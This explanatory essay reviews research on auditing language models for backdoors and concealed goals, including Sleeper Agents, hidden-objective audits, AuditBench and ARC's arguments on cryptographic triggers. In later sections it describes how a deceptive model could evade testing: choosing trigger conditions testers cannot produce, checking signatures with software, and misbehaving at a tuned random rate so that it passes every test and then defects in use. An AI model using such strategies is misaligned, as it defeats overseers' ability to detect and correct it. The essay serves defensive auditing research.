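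*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Switching off selected features suppressed the triggered behaviour, and switching on features associated with the trigger made the model change language, mainly to French, even when the trigger was absent. Researchers who knew the trigger could therefore find the mechanism by comparing prompts with and without it, but a tester looking for a concealed goal has no such pairs to compare.

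A concealed goal would probably also rely on ordinary abilities, since a model needs the same skills to plan useful tasks as harmful ones. A search for unfamiliar components could therefore miss it.

### Audits for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover a model's goal as well as what triggered its behavior. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They taught the model about these flaws through artificial documents and trained it to exploit some of them, but it also exploited others.

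Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't find it.

The training data gave those teams an advantage that a buyer rarely has, because its documents described the flaws that the model exploited. Investigators would find less in the data if a goal had arisen without such documents, although they might still see which behaviour had been rewarded.

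*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such comparisons easier to repeat by releasing 56 language models with 14 planted behaviours, including excessive deference to the user and secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. Of the tools an automated investigator tried, the most effective used other language models to generate many different prompts.

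Audit success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from artificial documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. More thorough training against confessing also made audits harder. Auditors therefore cannot apply a success rate from these models to a goal that nobody planted.

### What planting leaves out

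Researchers call these deliberately flawed systems "model organisms". AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) describes their purpose as studying how misalignment arises and whether it can be removed. Because researchers plant the flaw themselves, they can tell whether a detector has found it.

Planting a backdoor also creates some of the evidence that detectors use. Microsoft's scanner uses memorised examples that somebody put into the training data, though Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of them when they tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoors. The output is unusually predictable when whoever planted the backdoor chose a fixed response. A linear probe may work so well on the sleeper agents because their training taught them one sharp switch between two kinds of behaviour.

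One of their tests looked for a behaviour the researchers hadn't planted, censorship of sensitive political topics in the Chinese model Qwen2.5. The ranking score was 0.54 with the plain distance between activations and only 0.30 with the measure used in the table above, compared with 0.16 for a random order. So the method can detect a behaviour that comes from a company's normal training. But censorship depends on a recognisable topic, which a tester can ask about directly.

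The relevance of planted backdoors was already disputed when *Sleeper Agents* appeared. A commenter on LessWrong argued that *Sleeper Agents* showed only that backdoors can persist once present. The commenter found it easy to see how malicious people could plant them through training data, but harder to argue that they would arise naturally. A co-author replied on the Alignment Forum that the experiments went beyond ordinary backdoor research because the models reasoned in a way consistent with deceptive alignment.

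The reply makes the experiments more relevant to what happens after a deceptive model exists. It doesn't answer the commenter's main point, since the researchers also trained the models to reason that way. The experiments support the claim that if a model has such a policy, the safety training the researchers tried may leave it in place.

### A goal without a key holder

Nobody prepares inputs to trigger a learned goal, as someone does for Snoogle's backdoors, so the model has to recognise the right moment from the information it receives. The mechanism for doing this is somewhere in the weights or in the model's reasoning, and the owner can run the model as often as they like.

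The condition that activates a concealed goal also has to occur in normal use. A 256-bit signature will practically never appear by accident, so a goal that waited for one would never act. A goal that activates on one request in a million will act about 1,000 times in a billion requests, and the owner's records will contain the inputs. Snoogle's customers can also leave evidence, but Snoogle can decide how many customers it has.

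Ordinary training is also a poor way to build a signature verifier. A verifier has no effect on ordinary inputs, which is why a planted one can survive further training and why training on those inputs would provide no gradient for building one. Kaneko's language models failed to learn a rule based on a hard lattice-type problem even when given labelled examples of triggers. Nobody has shown that gradient descent produces cryptographic hiding without an attacker who designs it.

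Christiano makes a related argument about intelligent misbehaviour. Gradient descent can make part of a network capable only if that part does something during training, so a model that later plans a harmful action competently must use planning abilities that were already active on training inputs. Researchers could study those abilities on inputs they have, without first finding the trigger. A signature verifier, by contrast, can stay idle until it receives a valid signature.

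The model's trainers also have a full record of its training. ARC compares this with its own construction of an undetectable backdoor, which a defender can easily detect with the secret key used to build it. The training record might similarly help trainers detect a concealed goal. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests saving earlier versions of the model and using binary search to find where unacceptable behaviour began. With 1,000 saved versions, this takes about ten checks, and the trainers can then restart from just before that point. But at each check they have to recognise the problem in a model that may already conceal it.

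These arguments make cryptographic hiding unlikely, but a network can be hard to understand without cryptography. ARC considers it much more plausible that training would hide a mechanism in an informal sense, since researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside trained networks. No proof guarantees that such a mechanism will stay hidden, so better tools might reveal it.

### If the model can choose the condition

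Other differences from backdoors make concealed goals harder to deal with. ARC doubts that Christiano and colleagues' voting defence would work against deceptive alignment. The defence relies on a randomly chosen trigger, whereas the trigger for a concealed goal would depend on the model's own reasoning. New models trained on the suspect model's answers could also acquire the same goal for the same reasons as the original. Methods that favour simpler or more general solutions might not help either, because planning towards a goal may itself be such a solution.

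A capable model that can run programs doesn't need a verifier built into its weights by gradient descent, because it can multiply two numbers or check a digital signature with ordinary software. The concealed part would then be a plan to run the check, and the check could be as strong as any in cryptography. The arguments about what gradient descent can build would no longer apply, although the plan might show up in the model's written reasoning or tool use.

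Testers could respond by trying to remove every difference between tests and real use. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers what a deceptive model could do if they succeeded. It could still misbehave at random, in the hope of passing all the tests first. Suppose there are m tests and n real uses, and the model behaves well on each input with probability p. Its chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once in use is

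pᵐ(1 − pⁿ).

Suppose a model cannot tell m tests from n real uses, and behaves well each time with independent probability p. Its chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once in use is pᵐ(1 − pⁿ), which is largest when pⁿ = m/(m + n). With that p, a model that has passed every test misbehaves in use with probability n/(m + n). After a million tests, this is about 0.1% for 1,000 uses but 99.9% for a billion. Making tests indistinguishable from real use therefore helps most when there are few uses compared with tests, or when one failure does limited damage.

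If concealed goals depend on natural and recognisable conditions, testing a wide range of realistic prompts should uncover many of them. Prompts that nearly meet those conditions should produce weaker versions of the behaviour or at least unusual activations, as they did with the planted backdoors. Misbehaviour should also appear in usage logs soon after a model is deployed.

If capable models choose conditions that testers can't produce, query-only audits should find less as models improve, even when the goal remains. A false written claim to have factored RSA-2048 wouldn't change the model's behaviour, because the model would check it. The claim might still change the model's activations, which would be worth testing because testers can write it without knowing the factors. *Sleeper Agents* reports results on larger models and on training against false triggers that fit this second prediction,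 while the finding that partial triggers can set off planted backdoors fits the first.

Researchers also disagree about how likely deceptive alignment is. Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that it is the default outcome. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that the chance is below 1% for AI capable of transforming the world.

How much a clean audit should lower someone's estimate that a model has a concealed goal depends on the type of condition that triggers the goal. Suppose an audit would detect 90% of concealed goals with natural triggers. If it finds nothing, someone who initially put the probability of such a goal at 60% should lower it to about 13%, and someone who started at 1% should lower it to about 0.1%. If no tester can produce the trigger and the audit only queries the model, a clean result is equally likely with and without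 the goal, so neither person should change their estimate.
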